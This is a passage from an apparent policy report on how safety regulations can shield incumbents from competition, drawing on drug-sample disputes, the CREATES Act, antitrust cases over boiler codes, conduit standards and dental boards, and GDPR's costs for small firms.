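Celgene also made Revlimid, a relative of thalidomide that treats multiple myeloma and can cause serious birth defects. Mylan, a generic maker, wanted to copy both drugs. It began seeking Thalomid samples in 2004 and later asked for Revlimid, but Celgene did not sell it either drug. Mylan sued in federal court in New Jersey in 2014, accusing Celgene of illegally maintaining a monopoly.

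The companies gave very different accounts. According to Mylan, the FDA had said in 2007 that it did not intend Thalomid's restrictions to keep generic makers from testing the drug, and had accepted Mylan's plan for protecting the people in its study. Celgene kept asking for more information anyway. The Federalist Society article takes Celgene's side. It reports that Celgene supplied Thalomid to generic makers that documented their safeguards, and that Mylan refused to provide the information Celgene requested. Celgene wanted to prevent any fetus from being exposed to the drug, but it also wanted to protect itself from lawsuits and damage to its reputation.

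A bioequivalence study of this kind takes a few dozen healthy volunteers, and the company running it can leave out anyone who might become pregnant. They are much easier to protect than the thousands of patients who take the drug at home. Still, a single birth defect linked to a thalidomide trial would have been a disaster for everyone selling the drug, so Celgene had a legitimate reason to ask questions. If Mylan's account is right, it is harder to explain why Celgene kept asking questions for years after the FDA had accepted the answers.

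The FTC filed a brief arguing that Mylan's allegations, if true, would amount to an antitrust violation and that the suit should continue. The judge let the main claims go ahead. In 2018 the court ruled partly in Celgene's favor, and in 2019 Celgene settled by paying Mylan $62 million. No court decided whether Celgene's safety concerns were sincere.

Mylan had a difficult case because antitrust law generally lets even a monopolist choose its customers. Courts have allowed exceptions, but some apply them only when a company stops selling to a competitor it used to supply. In those courts, a generic maker asking for its first samples would lose whatever the brand company's motive. Most lawsuits that survived the early stages were settled, which left the law unclear for the next generic maker. GAO reported that, as of October 2019, the FTC had never itself sued a company for refusing samples.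 Three months later it sued the sellers of Daraprim, an old antiparasitic drug that had no REMS, and won.

### Tracleer and the question of pretext

The fullest evidence about a company's motives comes from a lawsuit over Tracleer, a drug for high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Tracleer can damage the liver and cause birth defects, so it too had a REMS. *Delay by a Thousand Denials* (Melamid 2026) follows the dispute from 2009, when generic makers began asking for samples. Four had asked by 2012, and the manufacturer, Actelion, refused them all. It settled with them in 2014. The drug's main patent expired in November 2015, but generics didn't reach the market until 2019.

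The City of Baltimore and a health plan for government employees then sued, claiming they had overpaid. A district judge dismissed the case as filed too late, counting from the 2014 settlement. A federal appeals court revived it in 2021, reasoning that buyers suffer no harm until they pay an inflated price, and that each overpriced sale harms them again. Buyers could therefore challenge a refusal long after the competitors had settled.

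Actelion's main defense was that its REMS allowed sales only through certified pharmacies to enrolled patients, with no exception for testing. In September 2024 the district judge refused to accept this without a trial, for three reasons that came out of the company's own records and testimony:

- Actelion had given Tracleer to academic researchers without requiring them to follow the REMS.
- An internal presentation had described regulatory requirements as a way to hold on to a drug's sales after its exclusivity ended.
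- In a 2013 email to one of the generic makers, the company had written that its right to refuse did not depend on the REMS.

The judge found that a jury could decide either way about the company's motive. The gifts to academics are the most telling of the three. A company that believed the rules forbade any sale outside the program could hardly have given the drug to researchers who ignored those rules, whereas an internal presentation may reflect one employee's ambitions.

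### Suboxone

Celgene and Actelion relied on restrictions the FDA had imposed. The maker of Suboxone, an opioid addiction treatment, went further and made its own safety claim. The British company Reckitt Benckiser sold Suboxone as a tablet, and its exclusive rights to the tablet ended in October 2009. In August 2010 the FDA approved a patented Reckitt film that dissolves under the tongue. Pharmacists can generally substitute a generic only for a brand drug in the same form, so they couldn't substitute generic tablets for the film. Generic makers would therefore find it hard to win patients who switched to the film before generic tablets arrived.

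Reckitt needed to give doctors and insurers a reason to prefer the film, and it chose child safety. It sold the tablets in bottles but wrapped each film separately, and it told doctors and state health programs that small children were less likely to take the film by accident. The danger to children was real, because a dose meant for an addicted adult can badly poison a toddler.

In January 2012, the FDA told Reckitt and the generic makers to develop a joint REMS for the tablets. The talks failed. Buyers who later sued alleged that Reckitt had only pretended to cooperate to slow its competitors down. The FDA eventually waived the joint REMS requirement for the generic makers, the first time it had done so.

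On September 25, 2012, Reckitt announced that it would withdraw its own tablets because of the risk to children. It also petitioned the FDA to hold back generic tablets unless they came with child-safety measures such as single-dose packaging. It cited an analysis of poison-center reports that showed far more accidental exposures with the tablets than with the film.

The FDA denied the petition on February 22, 2013, the last day of the 150-day limit in section 505(q), and approved two generic tablets the same day. It concluded that the data did not show that packaging explained the difference between the products, and that Reckitt had not withdrawn its tablets for safety reasons. If single-dose packaging would have solved the problem, Reckitt could have used it for its own tablets. The FDA also noted that the withdrawal closely coincided with the expected arrival of generics, and it referred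 Reckitt's conduct to the FTC.

The clearest proof that Reckitt's side misled people involves what it told a state Medicaid program. Reckitt spun off its Suboxone business as Indivior in 2014, and in July 2020 an Indivior subsidiary pleaded guilty to a felony charge of making false statements about health care. It admitted that in October 2012, a few weeks after the petition, it had sent the Massachusetts Medicaid program misleading information. The information indicated that the film had the lowest rate of accidental exposure among children of any drug of its kind in the state, which the data did not support. Massachusetts then agreed to cover the film for patients who lived with children under six.

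The table lists the main payments. Reckitt admitted no wrongdoing.

| Payer and year | Amount | What it resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Reckitt, 2019 | $1.4 billion | $647 million forfeited to the government, $700 million for civil claims, $50 million to the FTC |
| Indivior, 2020 | $600 million | $289 million in the criminal case, $300 million for civil claims, $10 million to the FTC |
| Indivior, 2023 | $517.5 million | $102.5 million to states, $385 million to direct buyers such as wholesalers, $30 million to health plans |

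Indivior's former chief executive, Shaun Thaxter, also pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and received a six-month prison sentence. The federal payments covered other allegations besides the children's safety claim, including that the companies had promoted Suboxone to doctors who prescribed it carelessly.

Prosecutors won a conviction over what the company told Massachusetts's state insurer, not over its petition. They had to show that the statement was false and that the company knew it, whereas punishing the petition as a sham would have required proof that it was objectively baseless. The child-safety claim was therefore most open to legal challenge when Reckitt's side used it to sell the film.

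### The brand companies' objections

Before Congress changed the law, brand companies had several arguments for refusing to supply samples to generic makers. They worried most that a volunteer injured in a competitor's study might sue them as the drug's maker and supplier. An FDA letter approving the study's safeguards might not protect them in court, and the generic maker's insurance might not cover the claim. An injury might also lead the FDA to tighten the restrictions on the brand drug.

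*A Second Look at the CREATES Act* also argues that patent law has never required an inventor to make its product for anyone, and that forcing a company to sell samples would in practice force it to manufacture extra batches for its competitors. Copies of biological drugs need larger trials, so a competitor might want enough for 500 or even 1,000 patients. The article also says the problem was small. Only 42 REMS restricted how people could use or distribute a drug, and most of the controversy concerned Thalomid, Revlimid, Tracleer and Letairis, all of which generic makers had already applied to copy.

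The article describes ways around both obstacles. The FDA could let a generic maker compare its drug with published data, as it might when the original has left the market, and it could always waive the requirement for a shared program. The FDA did have these powers, but the waivers came slowly. Two generic makers told GAO that theirs took almost a year. A pending application also doesn't show that samples were easy to get, since a company might have waited years for them before it could apply.

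The liability argument deserves the most weight, because a company can believe that a competitor's study is safe and still fear losing a lawsuit over it. But the argument supports limiting the supplier's liability, which is a much smaller step than refusing to sell.

### The CREATES Act

In December 2019 Congress passed the Creating and Restoring Equal Access to Equivalent Samples (CREATES) Act. It lets companies developing generics or copies of biological drugs sue for samples of the original drug, whether or not the FDA requires a safety program (REMS) for it.

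If the drug has restrictions on its use, the developer must first get an authorization from the FDA. For a study in people, the developer submits its protocol, consent forms and information for volunteers, and the agency checks that the protections are comparable to those in the REMS. For a study without people, the developer only has to agree to any conditions the FDA sets. The developer then sends the authorization and a written request to a named corporate officer at the brand company by certified or registered mail. *Overview*, a set of slides by Coleman, an FDA lawyer, lists the deadlines.

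| Step | Drug with REMS restrictions | Any other drug |
|---|---|---|
| FDA decides on authorization | 120 days | not needed |
| Brand company makes an offer | 20 days | 14 days |
| Developer accepts | 10 days | 7 days |
| Brand company delivers | 31 days | 31 days |

The brand company's time starts on the day it has both the request and the authorization. It can't charge more than the wholesale price or attach other conditions, which rules out the long exchanges over insurance and documents that Mylan described. The middle two deadlines protect the brand company by giving it a defense in court if it makes a proper offer in time and the developer doesn't accept. The 2016 version of the bill had no such defense, and adding it was one of the concessions Congress made to brand companies before passing the bill. A company can also defend itself by showing that it had stopped selling the drug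 and had none to supply, or that its distributors were free to sell the samples.

A developer that wins gets its legal fees and a court order for the samples, which the court can issue before deciding how much the brand company owes. If the company had no legitimate business reason for the delay, or disobeyed the order, the court also awards the developer a sum large enough to deter such conduct. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, that sum can be up to all the revenue the company earned from the drug between the 31st day and the day it delivered the samples.

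The cap changes the arithmetic of refusing. Take again the invented drug that earns $25 million a month, and suppose that each month without samples delays the generic by a month. The brand company gains $8.75 million in profit from each month of delay, while the largest penalty is $25 million for each month. If *q* is the chance that a court imposes the full penalty, refusing stops paying once

q × $25 million > $8.75 million

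or when *q* passes 35%. Before the Act, the company risked little except an antitrust suit that could take years and might fail because it had never sold to the generic maker. A court might award less than the maximum, which would raise the 35%, but legal fees and bad publicity would lower it.

Congress dealt with the joint safety program more simply, by letting a generic maker use a separate program with comparable protections without first proving that a joint one is too burdensome. The FDA can require a joint program only if no separate one would be good enough. An earlier version of the law would have let generic makers sue over failed negotiations, with a judge setting the terms. Under the final law, the brand company can still refuse to share its program, but it can no longer delay the generic by doing so.

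Separate programs for the same medicine can duplicate paperwork, and pharmacists' groups had warned the FDA that they would mean several registrations and sets of forms. Before 2019 the agency limited this duplication by granting waivers only to generic makers that agreed to share their program with later ones.

The Act protects the brand company from any claim that arises because the developer failed to follow adequate safeguards while testing, transporting, storing or disposing of the drug. The FDA's authorization must also state that supplying the samples does not violate the REMS. These provisions address most of the brand company's legal concerns. The wording doesn't clearly cover a volunteer who is hurt even though the developer followed every safeguard, but that person would have little ground for blaming the brand company. The Act does not protect the brand company's reputation if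 a trial goes wrong.

### What has changed since 2019

Developers have used the FDA's authorizations much more than they used its old letters. The agency had issued 60 authorizations and denied only two by around September 2022, when it published draft guidance on the process, according to Citeline's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline*. It issued 12 letters in the three years from 2016 to 2018. An authorization is more useful than a letter because a developer can use it in court, which probably explains much of the increase. These counts don't measure how many developers received samples, or how quickly.

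Few generic makers have needed to sue. Cox (2024) reports in *CREATES Act unfairly tips the scales to generics* that by December 2024 only two cases had cited the Act, and both ended before a court ruled on the merits. Cox, a lawyer who objects to the law, acknowledges that the generic industry says refusals have entirely or almost entirely disappeared and credits the mere existence of the Act. Kades, a supporter, told a Senate subcommittee that the Act had effectively eliminated two anticompetitive strategies.

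The near absence of lawsuits could mean that the penalty is working, since a company facing the loss of all its revenue from a drug would hand over the samples. It could also mean that developers seldom ask for them. Statements from the generic industry point to the first explanation, and the industry would have good reason to complain if refusals continued. But Cox notes that there is almost no information on how many requests companies receive, how much they supply, or how long delivery takes.

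Cox complains that Congress gave generic makers too much. The developer decides how much of the drug it needs, and the brand company has no formal way to check that the requester is really developing a medicine. This problem led to one of the two lawsuits. In January 2024, Eisai asked a Delaware court to declare that it owed NewLife Medicals no samples of Leqembi, its Alzheimer's treatment. According to Swan, Eisai suspected that NewLife wanted to pass the drug to others, including some in countries where regulators had not yet approved it. Eisai dropped the suit after the two sides talked.

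Cox also fears that a company acting in good faith could forfeit its revenue for missing a deadline. That seems unlikely, because the court must first find that the company had no legitimate business reason for the delay or had defied an order. The company could still have to pay the other side's legal fees. The Leqembi dispute shows a more practical gap, which is that a developer of a drug without REMS restrictions never has to show the FDA its plans.

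The FDA has since taken down its public list of drugs that generic makers couldn't get. The agency explains in *Access to Product Samples* that the list had served its purpose, because developers now have to request samples from the brand company and take their complaints to court. As a result, the FDA and the public may never learn of a refusal that doesn't lead to a lawsuit.

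## Safety codes and licences controlled by competitors

Drug companies that wanted to delay a generic had to work through the FDA or around it, and the agency made the final decision. In other industries, competitors have sometimes made the safety decision themselves, as members of the committee that interpreted a technical code or the board that licensed a profession. American governments rely heavily on such bodies. Private associations write codes for boilers, wiring and fire protection, and states and cities adopt them as law, often unchanged. In three cases, the Supreme Court worked out when antitrust law applies to the people who control these decisions.

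### A letter about boiler safety

If the water in a heating boiler runs low, the boiler can overheat or explode. A low-water fuel cutoff prevents this by stopping the fuel. For decades McDonnell & Miller (M&M) dominated the market with a cutoff that used a float, which dropped with the water level. In the mid-1960s a newcomer, Hydrolevel, began selling a cutoff that used a fixed probe. Boiling water surges and bubbles, so its surface can briefly dip below the probe while the boiler is still safe. Hydrolevel built in a short time delay so that these dips would not cut off the fuel.

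In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, an M&M customer for several years, switched to Hydrolevel. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) describes M&M's response. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a nonprofit with more than 90,000 members, published a boiler code that 46 states had adopted. John James, an M&M vice president, was vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the code's part on fuel cutoffs. He and other M&M officials met with the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive at a boiler insurance company. James and Hardin then drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and they worded it to get a negative answer.

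Another M&M executive sent the letter. ASME's staff routinely forwarded such questions to the subcommittee's chairman, Hardin, so he answered a question he had helped to write. He treated the answer as "unofficial", so he didn't have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed it without checking it and mailed it on the society's stationery.

Hardin wrote that a cutoff must act immediately when the water falls to the lowest visible part of the gauge, and that with a delay nobody could be sure the water would not sink to a dangerous level. The argument doesn't hold up, because if the water could drop an inch during the delay, an installer could mount the probe an inch higher.

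M&M's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's device did not meet the code. Hydrolevel found out months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. In June 1972 ASME wrote that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it added a warning about them that James, who by then chaired the subcommittee, had suggested. Customers stayed wary. ASME later investigated and cleared all its officials without discovering that James had helped write the original question. His role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold everything it owned, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

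The evidence of intent was unusually direct. In 1973 an M&M executive recommended in writing that the company keep James because he was good at getting code-writing bodies to "legislate" for its products. The executive called this a major reason for M&M's success and noted that the company had more than 70% of the market.

M&M and Hardin's employer settled for $725,000 and $75,000, which left ASME as the only defendant. It argued that it had gained nothing from the scheme and had never approved it. Six of the nine justices upheld the verdict against ASME, and five of them adopted a broad rule that a standard-setting body is liable when its officers misuse the authority it appears to have given them, even if they do so only to benefit their employers. Hardin's letter hurt Hydrolevel because it came from ASME, and only ASME could change the procedures that had let him write it alone. If ASME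 were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have a reason to know as little as possible about what its officers did. The Court didn't decide how antitrust law would treat a good-faith reading of a code with reasonable safety grounds, because the case did not involve one.

Justice Powell, dissenting, noted that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone. One dishonest answer had exposed it to a judgment of about $7.5 million, more than nine times what the two companies behind the scheme had paid, though an appeals court had ordered the amount recalculated. Powell believed that no procedure could stop a determined fraud and that ASME might stop answering questions to protect itself. The majority replied that ASME had already found a better protection in publishing all written questions about its codes along with its answers. It began doing this after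 the Hydrolevel affair and had corrected a few answers after review. Publication would not have stopped Hardin from writing his letter, but Hydrolevel could have challenged the letter before losing customers because of it.

### A packed vote on plastic conduit

Wires in large buildings run through tubing called conduit, and in 1980 almost all conduit sold in the United States was steel. That year Indian Head began selling conduit made of PVC, a plastic. It said plastic conduit was more flexible than steel, cheaper to install and less likely to cause short circuits. It asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve plastic conduit in the 1981 edition of its National Electrical Code. Twenty-five states and the District of Columbia had enacted that code word for word, and 19 other states had adopted it with only minor changes. Many insurers, inspectors and contractors would not accept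 a product that the code left out.

Opponents claimed that burning PVC could fill a high-rise building with toxic fumes. This concern had substance, unlike Hardin's argument about time delays. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the concern had a scientific basis in 1980. A jury had found that Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, acted at least partly out of a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe.

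One of the association's professional panels approved the plastic conduit anyway, which left the decision to a simple majority of the members at the 1980 annual meeting. Allied and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no, and paid more than $100,000 for their memberships and expenses. Allied's 155 recruits included the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. None of the recruits spoke against the proposal, and few had the technical documents needed to follow the discussion. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted, the other members favored it by 390 to 164.

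The association's board rejected Indian Head's appeal because the steel companies had not broken the rules, although they had circumvented them. The association later allowed plastic conduit in buildings of one or two stories in its 1984 code, and in buildings of any height in its 1987 code. The three-year delay for taller buildings is consistent with the concern about fumes, though the justices did not explain what resolved that concern. But it was a poor reason to keep plastic out of low buildings. The jury found that Allied could have expressed its opposition in ways that restricted competition less.

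Allied's defense relied on the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which protects companies that petition the government. Allied argued that persuading the association was the most effective way to influence the law because so many states enacted the code. The Court agreed that Allied had genuinely wanted to influence governments, so the sham exception did not apply, but it still denied protection by seven votes to two.

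Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, began by noting that no government had given the association official authority and that some of its members stood to profit from restricting competition. Competitors who agree on a product standard also implicitly agree not to make or buy certain products. Antitrust law allows this because standards can benefit buyers, but only on the understanding that the association relies on objective expert judgment and has procedures that keep interested members from biasing the result. Courts therefore usually weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition instead of banning such agreements outright, though they are stricter with joint efforts to enforce a standard. Allied had obeyed the association's rules to the letter, but this did not by itself protect it from liability, because otherwise any association could excuse its members by writing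 weak rules.

Brennan also wrote that the steel companies were free to lobby state and local governments together, run publicity campaigns, and present accurate scientific evidence to a nonpartisan standards body. But they could not fill that body with voters who shared their financial interest.

Indian Head's damages, $3.8 million before tripling, covered the profits it lost because exclusion from the code made its product look bad to customers, but not its losses from governments enacting the code. Allied itself argued that most of the harm to competition came from the enactments. An excluded company may therefore recover only the smaller part of its loss, which makes the threat of a lawsuit weakest when governments give a private code the force of law.

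Justice White dissented, joined by Justice O'Connor. If state legislatures wrote electrical codes themselves, White observed, Allied and its allies could testify against plastic without any antitrust risk, whatever their motives. He saw no reason for that to change when legislatures left the drafting to an association. More than 400 private organizations wrote such codes, and White feared that a company with honest doubts about a competitor's product would keep quiet, because winning the argument could lead to a suit for triple damages in which a jury would decide what was safe. Brennan answered that the ruling covered interested parties who exercised decision-making authority, not those who only tried to persuade others. White thought this limit offered little protection because manufacturers usually vote in these organizations.

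### Dentists and teeth whitening

The third case involved a state agency, the North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners, which licenses the state's dentists. Six of its eight members must be practicing dentists, elected by other dentists. The seventh is a dental hygienist elected by hygienists, and the governor appoints the eighth to represent consumers.

Dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth in the 1990s. By 2003 people without dental licenses were doing it for less, and dentists complained to the state's Board of Dental Examiners. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, few of the complaints warned of harm to consumers and most were about the low prices. The Board put one of its dentists in charge of an investigation, and its hygienist and consumer member took no part. The Board's chief operations officer said it was "going forth to do battle". Eight of the 10 people who served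 on the Board in those years earned substantial fees from whitening teeth.

From 2006 the Board sent at least 47 letters on official letterhead ordering whiteners and their suppliers to stop, often warning that practicing dentistry without a license is a crime. It also told mall operators that the whitening kiosks were breaking the law and suggested they consider evicting them. The cheaper whiteners left the market. But the statute did not mention whitening, which did not exist when legislators passed it. The Board could have proposed a formal rule, which a state commission would have had to approve, or asked a court to stop the whiteners, but it did neither.

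The FTC filed a complaint against the Board in 2010. The Board argued that it was protecting public safety, but the FTC rejected this defense, citing "a wealth of evidence" that teeth whitening by non-dentists is safe. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the dispute was over whether antitrust law applied to the Board at all.

Antitrust law doesn't restrict a state's own decisions to limit competition. The Supreme Court held this in 1943 in *Parker v. Brown*, a case about a California program that supported raisin prices. If North Carolina's legislature had reserved teeth whitening for dentists, the whiteners would have had no antitrust case, however weak the safety argument. The Board argued that, as a state agency, it had the same immunity. The American Dental Association (2014) and the American Medical Association, among others, filed a brief supporting it.

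In *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that a regulatory body controlled by active participants in the market it regulates has antitrust immunity only if the state has clearly expressed a policy of limiting competition and actively supervises how the body carries it out. The Court ruled against the Board. Justice Kennedy's opinion cited the structural risk that people in the board members' position would confuse their own interests with the state's goals, and it did not question the members' good faith.

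This reasoning makes such cases much easier to bring. Carpenter and Moss would require proof that an industry intended to bend policy and acted effectively to do it, while the Court needed to know only who held the votes and whether anyone independent was checking the board. A board that loses immunity has to defend its conduct under the same antitrust rules as a private trade association. The ruling does not show that the board is captured or has broken the law.

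### What active supervision requires

Supervision does not have to mean daily involvement or control over every decision. The state's review has to give realistic assurance that a decision promotes state policy and not merely the members' own interests. The Court listed four minimum requirements. The supervisor must

- review the substance of the decision, and not only the procedure that led to it;
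- have the power to veto or change it;
- actually make a decision, because the possibility of a review is not enough;
- not be an active participant in the same market.

The Board could not meet any of these requirements because it had no supervisor and didn't claim to have one. North Carolina's officials may not have known that the dentists had decided whitening was dentistry.

The third requirement is the easiest to fail. The National Law Review describes an arrangement in which a state commissioner has 15 days to tell a board that its decision is only "proposed", after which she or someone she appoints can review, change or reject it. She is supervising the board if she reads each decision and lets the good ones stand, but the state has only the potential for supervision if the 15 days usually pass without anyone reading the decision.

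Justice Alito dissented, joined by Justices Scalia and Thomas. He didn't claim that the dentists had acted for the public, and observed that professions had often used licensing for their own benefit. But California's raisin program had also openly benefited the growers, who had to request and approve it, and in 1943 the Court had not asked who was in control. States had staffed medical and dental boards with practitioners since before Congress passed the first federal antitrust law in 1890. He also argued that a test based only on who sits on the board is crude, because regulators can fall under an industry's influence in many ways.

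Alito's practical questions were harder to dismiss. He asked whether a "controlling number" of market participants could be less than a majority, and whether the result would change if the dentists on a board didn't whiten teeth. In guidance published in October 2015, the FTC's staff answered the second question broadly. They counted anyone the board licenses, or who provides a service it regulates, as an active market participant, which would include an orthodontist who has never whitened a tooth.

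The ruling also affected licensing boards outside dentistry. By February 2016, lawyers for the California Board of Occupational Therapy were briefing its members on the ruling and the FTC's guidance. The law firm Jones Day reported that a federal court had refused to dismiss an antitrust challenge to the Texas Medical Board's new telemedicine rules.

### Whether excluding competitors costs expertise

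Alito and White both objected that the people who best understand a product or a profession usually earn their living from it, and their objection applies to any safety body. Alito wrote that a dental board made up of accountants would be less likely to favor dentists but would know little about dentistry. White believed that legislatures trusted private codes because the people who design, make and sell the products help to write them.

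The three cases weaken this objection. Hardin kept his answer away from the other engineers on his subcommittee. The steel companies' recruits defeated a proposal that a professional panel had approved, and most of them couldn't have followed the technical discussion. The dentists on the North Carolina board did have relevant knowledge, but the complaints that prompted them to act were mostly about prices. The competitors' control added little expertise, and in the first two cases they bypassed or overruled the experts already involved.

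Experts can also contribute without having the deciding vote. In the Vancocin dispute, the FDA asked sixteen outside experts for advice and then made the decision itself. Brennan noted that some standards bodies consist of experts with no financial interest in suppressing competition. The Court also left states free to put practitioners in charge. Dentists can keep their majority on a board if an independent official reviews what they do to competitors.

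The objection is stronger where nearly everyone with the relevant knowledge works for an interested company, as may be true of the proposed AI industry bodies. An official who knows little about the field may end up approving whatever the experts recommend, which would satisfy the Court's requirements on paper without protecting anyone. A state that wants real supervision therefore has to employ people who can judge the safety claim themselves, an expense that leaving the decision to the profession was supposed to avoid.

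## Seven tests for a proposed safety rule

In the disputes over drugs, boiler parts, plastic conduit and teeth whitening, a few facts determined who got into the market. One company held the only samples, another gained from every month of waiting, and a third brought the most voters to the meeting. The seven tests below can help lawmakers look for most of these facts before they pass a rule. They address two separate matters: the rule's safety benefit (the harm it would prevent) and entrenchment (the advantage it would give incumbents over entrants).

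| Test | Question | Main cases behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Does the rule name a harm, rest on evidence, and bind the firms whose products pose most of it? | Suboxone, truck weight limits |
| Alternatives | Would a rule that excludes fewer firms be as safe? | Plastic conduit, boiler cutoffs |
| Cost | How does the burden vary with a firm's size, compared with the risk? | The 1962 drug amendments |
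| Access | Does compliance require something a competitor controls? | Thalomid, Tracleer |
| Delay | Who gains from time, and is there a deadline? | Vancocin |
| Control | Do competitors write or apply the standard? | Boiler code, dental board |
| Correction | Can a shut-out firm get a timely remedy, do outcomes become public, and does the rule expire or come up for review? | Hydrolevel, the CREATES Act |

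### Harm

People can weigh a rule against a specific harm, such as toddlers poisoned by loose tablets, because poison centers count the calls, but "risks to the public" is too vague to weigh. The best evidence comes from injury reports, controlled trials and laboratory tests run by people who don't gain from the result. When an incumbent proposes the rule, it also helps to check whether its own product would comply. Reckitt, for example, wanted generic makers to use child-safe packaging for Suboxone tablets after selling its own in bottles.

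The Thalomid safety program passes this test. Nobody doubted that thalidomide could cause birth defects, and the program restricted Celgene's own sales before any generic existed. The Texas truck limits fail because trucks that competed with the railroad did no more damage to the road than other trucks.

Rules can also miss the main source of harm by exempting products already on sale. According to the 1983 article *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers*, American law mostly screened new products before sale but only set standards for old ones, and Congress kept this division even within single agencies such as the FDA. There is a case for this, since old products have a record that new ones lack. But if old products cause most of the injuries, screening only new ones protects incumbents and does little for the public.

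The biggest AI firms do not always pose the most danger, because a small company can modify a powerful model that someone else built. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that such changes can add dangerous capabilities or disable the original safeguards, sometimes by accident. A rule that covered only the original developers could miss this risk.

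Passing the harm test means only that some rule may be worth having, not necessarily the proposed one. The fumes from burning plastic conduit were a real concern, but the steel companies used that concern to keep plastic out of buildings where the danger was slight.

### Alternatives

A good way to look for alternatives is to write down the result the rule has to achieve, then list the products and firms that could achieve it. A boiler's fuel cutoff has to act before the water reaches a dangerous level. A rule based on that level would have allowed Hydrolevel's device, but Hardin's rule about timing excluded it. The conduit vote fails this test for a similar reason. The electrical code could have allowed plastic conduit in low buildings first, as it did three years later.

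The strongest evidence comes from places that have tried a milder rule. If a neighboring state has had one for ten years, its injury figures can show whether the stricter rule makes people any safer. If no such comparison exists, a regulator can try the milder version on part of the market. The CREATES Act passes the test by letting a generic drug maker run its own safety program if the protections are comparable to the brand-name maker's.

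A milder rule tends to look good until someone has to enforce it. A regulator with thirty inspectors may need a simple ban, even if one with three hundred could achieve the same safety with a careful set of conditions. People who oppose any rule at all can also keep proposing milder ones. Defenders of a strict rule can mislead too, by pointing to an exception that hardly anyone can use, such as the FDA's rare waivers of the joint safety program.

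### Cost

Some compliance costs are the same for every firm, such as an annual audit or a safety officer's salary. Others grow with the firm's sales. If *F* is the yearly fixed cost, *R* the firm's revenue, and *v* the variable cost as a share of revenue, then

burden = F / R + v

and the fixed part is what favors large firms. Take an invented rule that costs every firm $3 million a year and nothing more.

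| Annual revenue | Burden |
|---|---|
| $5 billion | 0.06% |
| $500 million | 0.6% |
| $20 million | 15% |

If lawmakers think 1% of revenue is tolerable, the rule's $3 million cost is too high for any firm with revenue under $300 million. Whether the smallest firm should be exempt also depends on how much harm its product does. If the product does $1 million of harm in an average year and the rule would prevent half of it, the firm would spend $3 million to prevent $500,000 of harm. If the product does $50 million of harm, the same rule prevents $25 million, and it is worth having even if it puts the firm out of business.

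*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas 1990) used productivity trends in Britain to estimate how American drug companies would have done without the FDA's rules. Firms with small research budgets suffered devastating losses in research productivity. The largest firms' research productivity fell only moderately, and they apparently came out ahead overall because the sales they gained from weaker competition were worth more than the research they lost. Salop and Scheffman's theory predicts this result when a rule costs every firm something but costs small firms more.

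The comparison can't separate the cost of the rules from the effect of the FDA's greater familiarity with large companies, which Carpenter's model suggests would speed up their approvals. It also doesn't show how many of the lost drugs would have helped patients, since Congress intended the 1962 law to keep out drugs that didn't work.

### What European privacy law did to small firms

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, offers more recent evidence. It limits how firms may use personal data, though it isn't a safety rule in the usual sense. Regulators could enforce it against firms of every size from May 25, 2018. The maximum fine is 4% of worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. For firms with revenue below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €20 million, which, like a fixed cost, is a larger share of revenue for smaller firms.

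Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare EU firms with similar US firms. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing. The researchers estimated that this change was equivalent to an average increase of 22% in the cost of data, with an increase of about 29% for the smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest fifth.

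Because data is a small part of most firms' costs, these increases raised total production costs by only an estimated 0.08% in manufacturing and 0.62% in software. The estimates leave out fixed costs such as hiring a data protection officer, so they probably understate how much lighter the burden was for large firms than for small ones. Surveys that Demirer and colleagues cite put the cost of compliance at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. At those costs, a large company spends a smaller share of its revenue on compliance than a smaller one if its revenue is more than about 41 times as large.

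A second study, *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024), tracked the profits of more than 276,000 companies outside the EU and compared them by how much their industries sold to European consumers. Among technology firms, profits fell by 2.1% at those with more exposure to Europe, while their sales held up. The effect was no longer detectable from 2019, which suggests that much of the cost was a one-time adjustment. Small firms did worse when the researchers measured size by employees or assets, but not when they measured it by sales, and the database contains too few small firms to settle whether they were hit harder.

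Higher costs for small firms don't necessarily shift market share to large ones. The best place to look for that effect is web technology, the outside services that websites use for tasks such as showing advertisements and counting visitors. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, scanned more than 27,000 websites throughout 2018, posing as a user in France. A week after the GDPR took effect, the sites were using 15% fewer outside services. Market concentration had risen by 17% on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly.

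Google and Facebook accounted for the rise in concentration. When Johnson and colleagues left out those two companies, concentration fell by 6%. Among websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google. Concentration rose about as much on sites that asked visitors for consent as on sites that didn't, so the rise probably came from the websites' choices rather than their visitors'.

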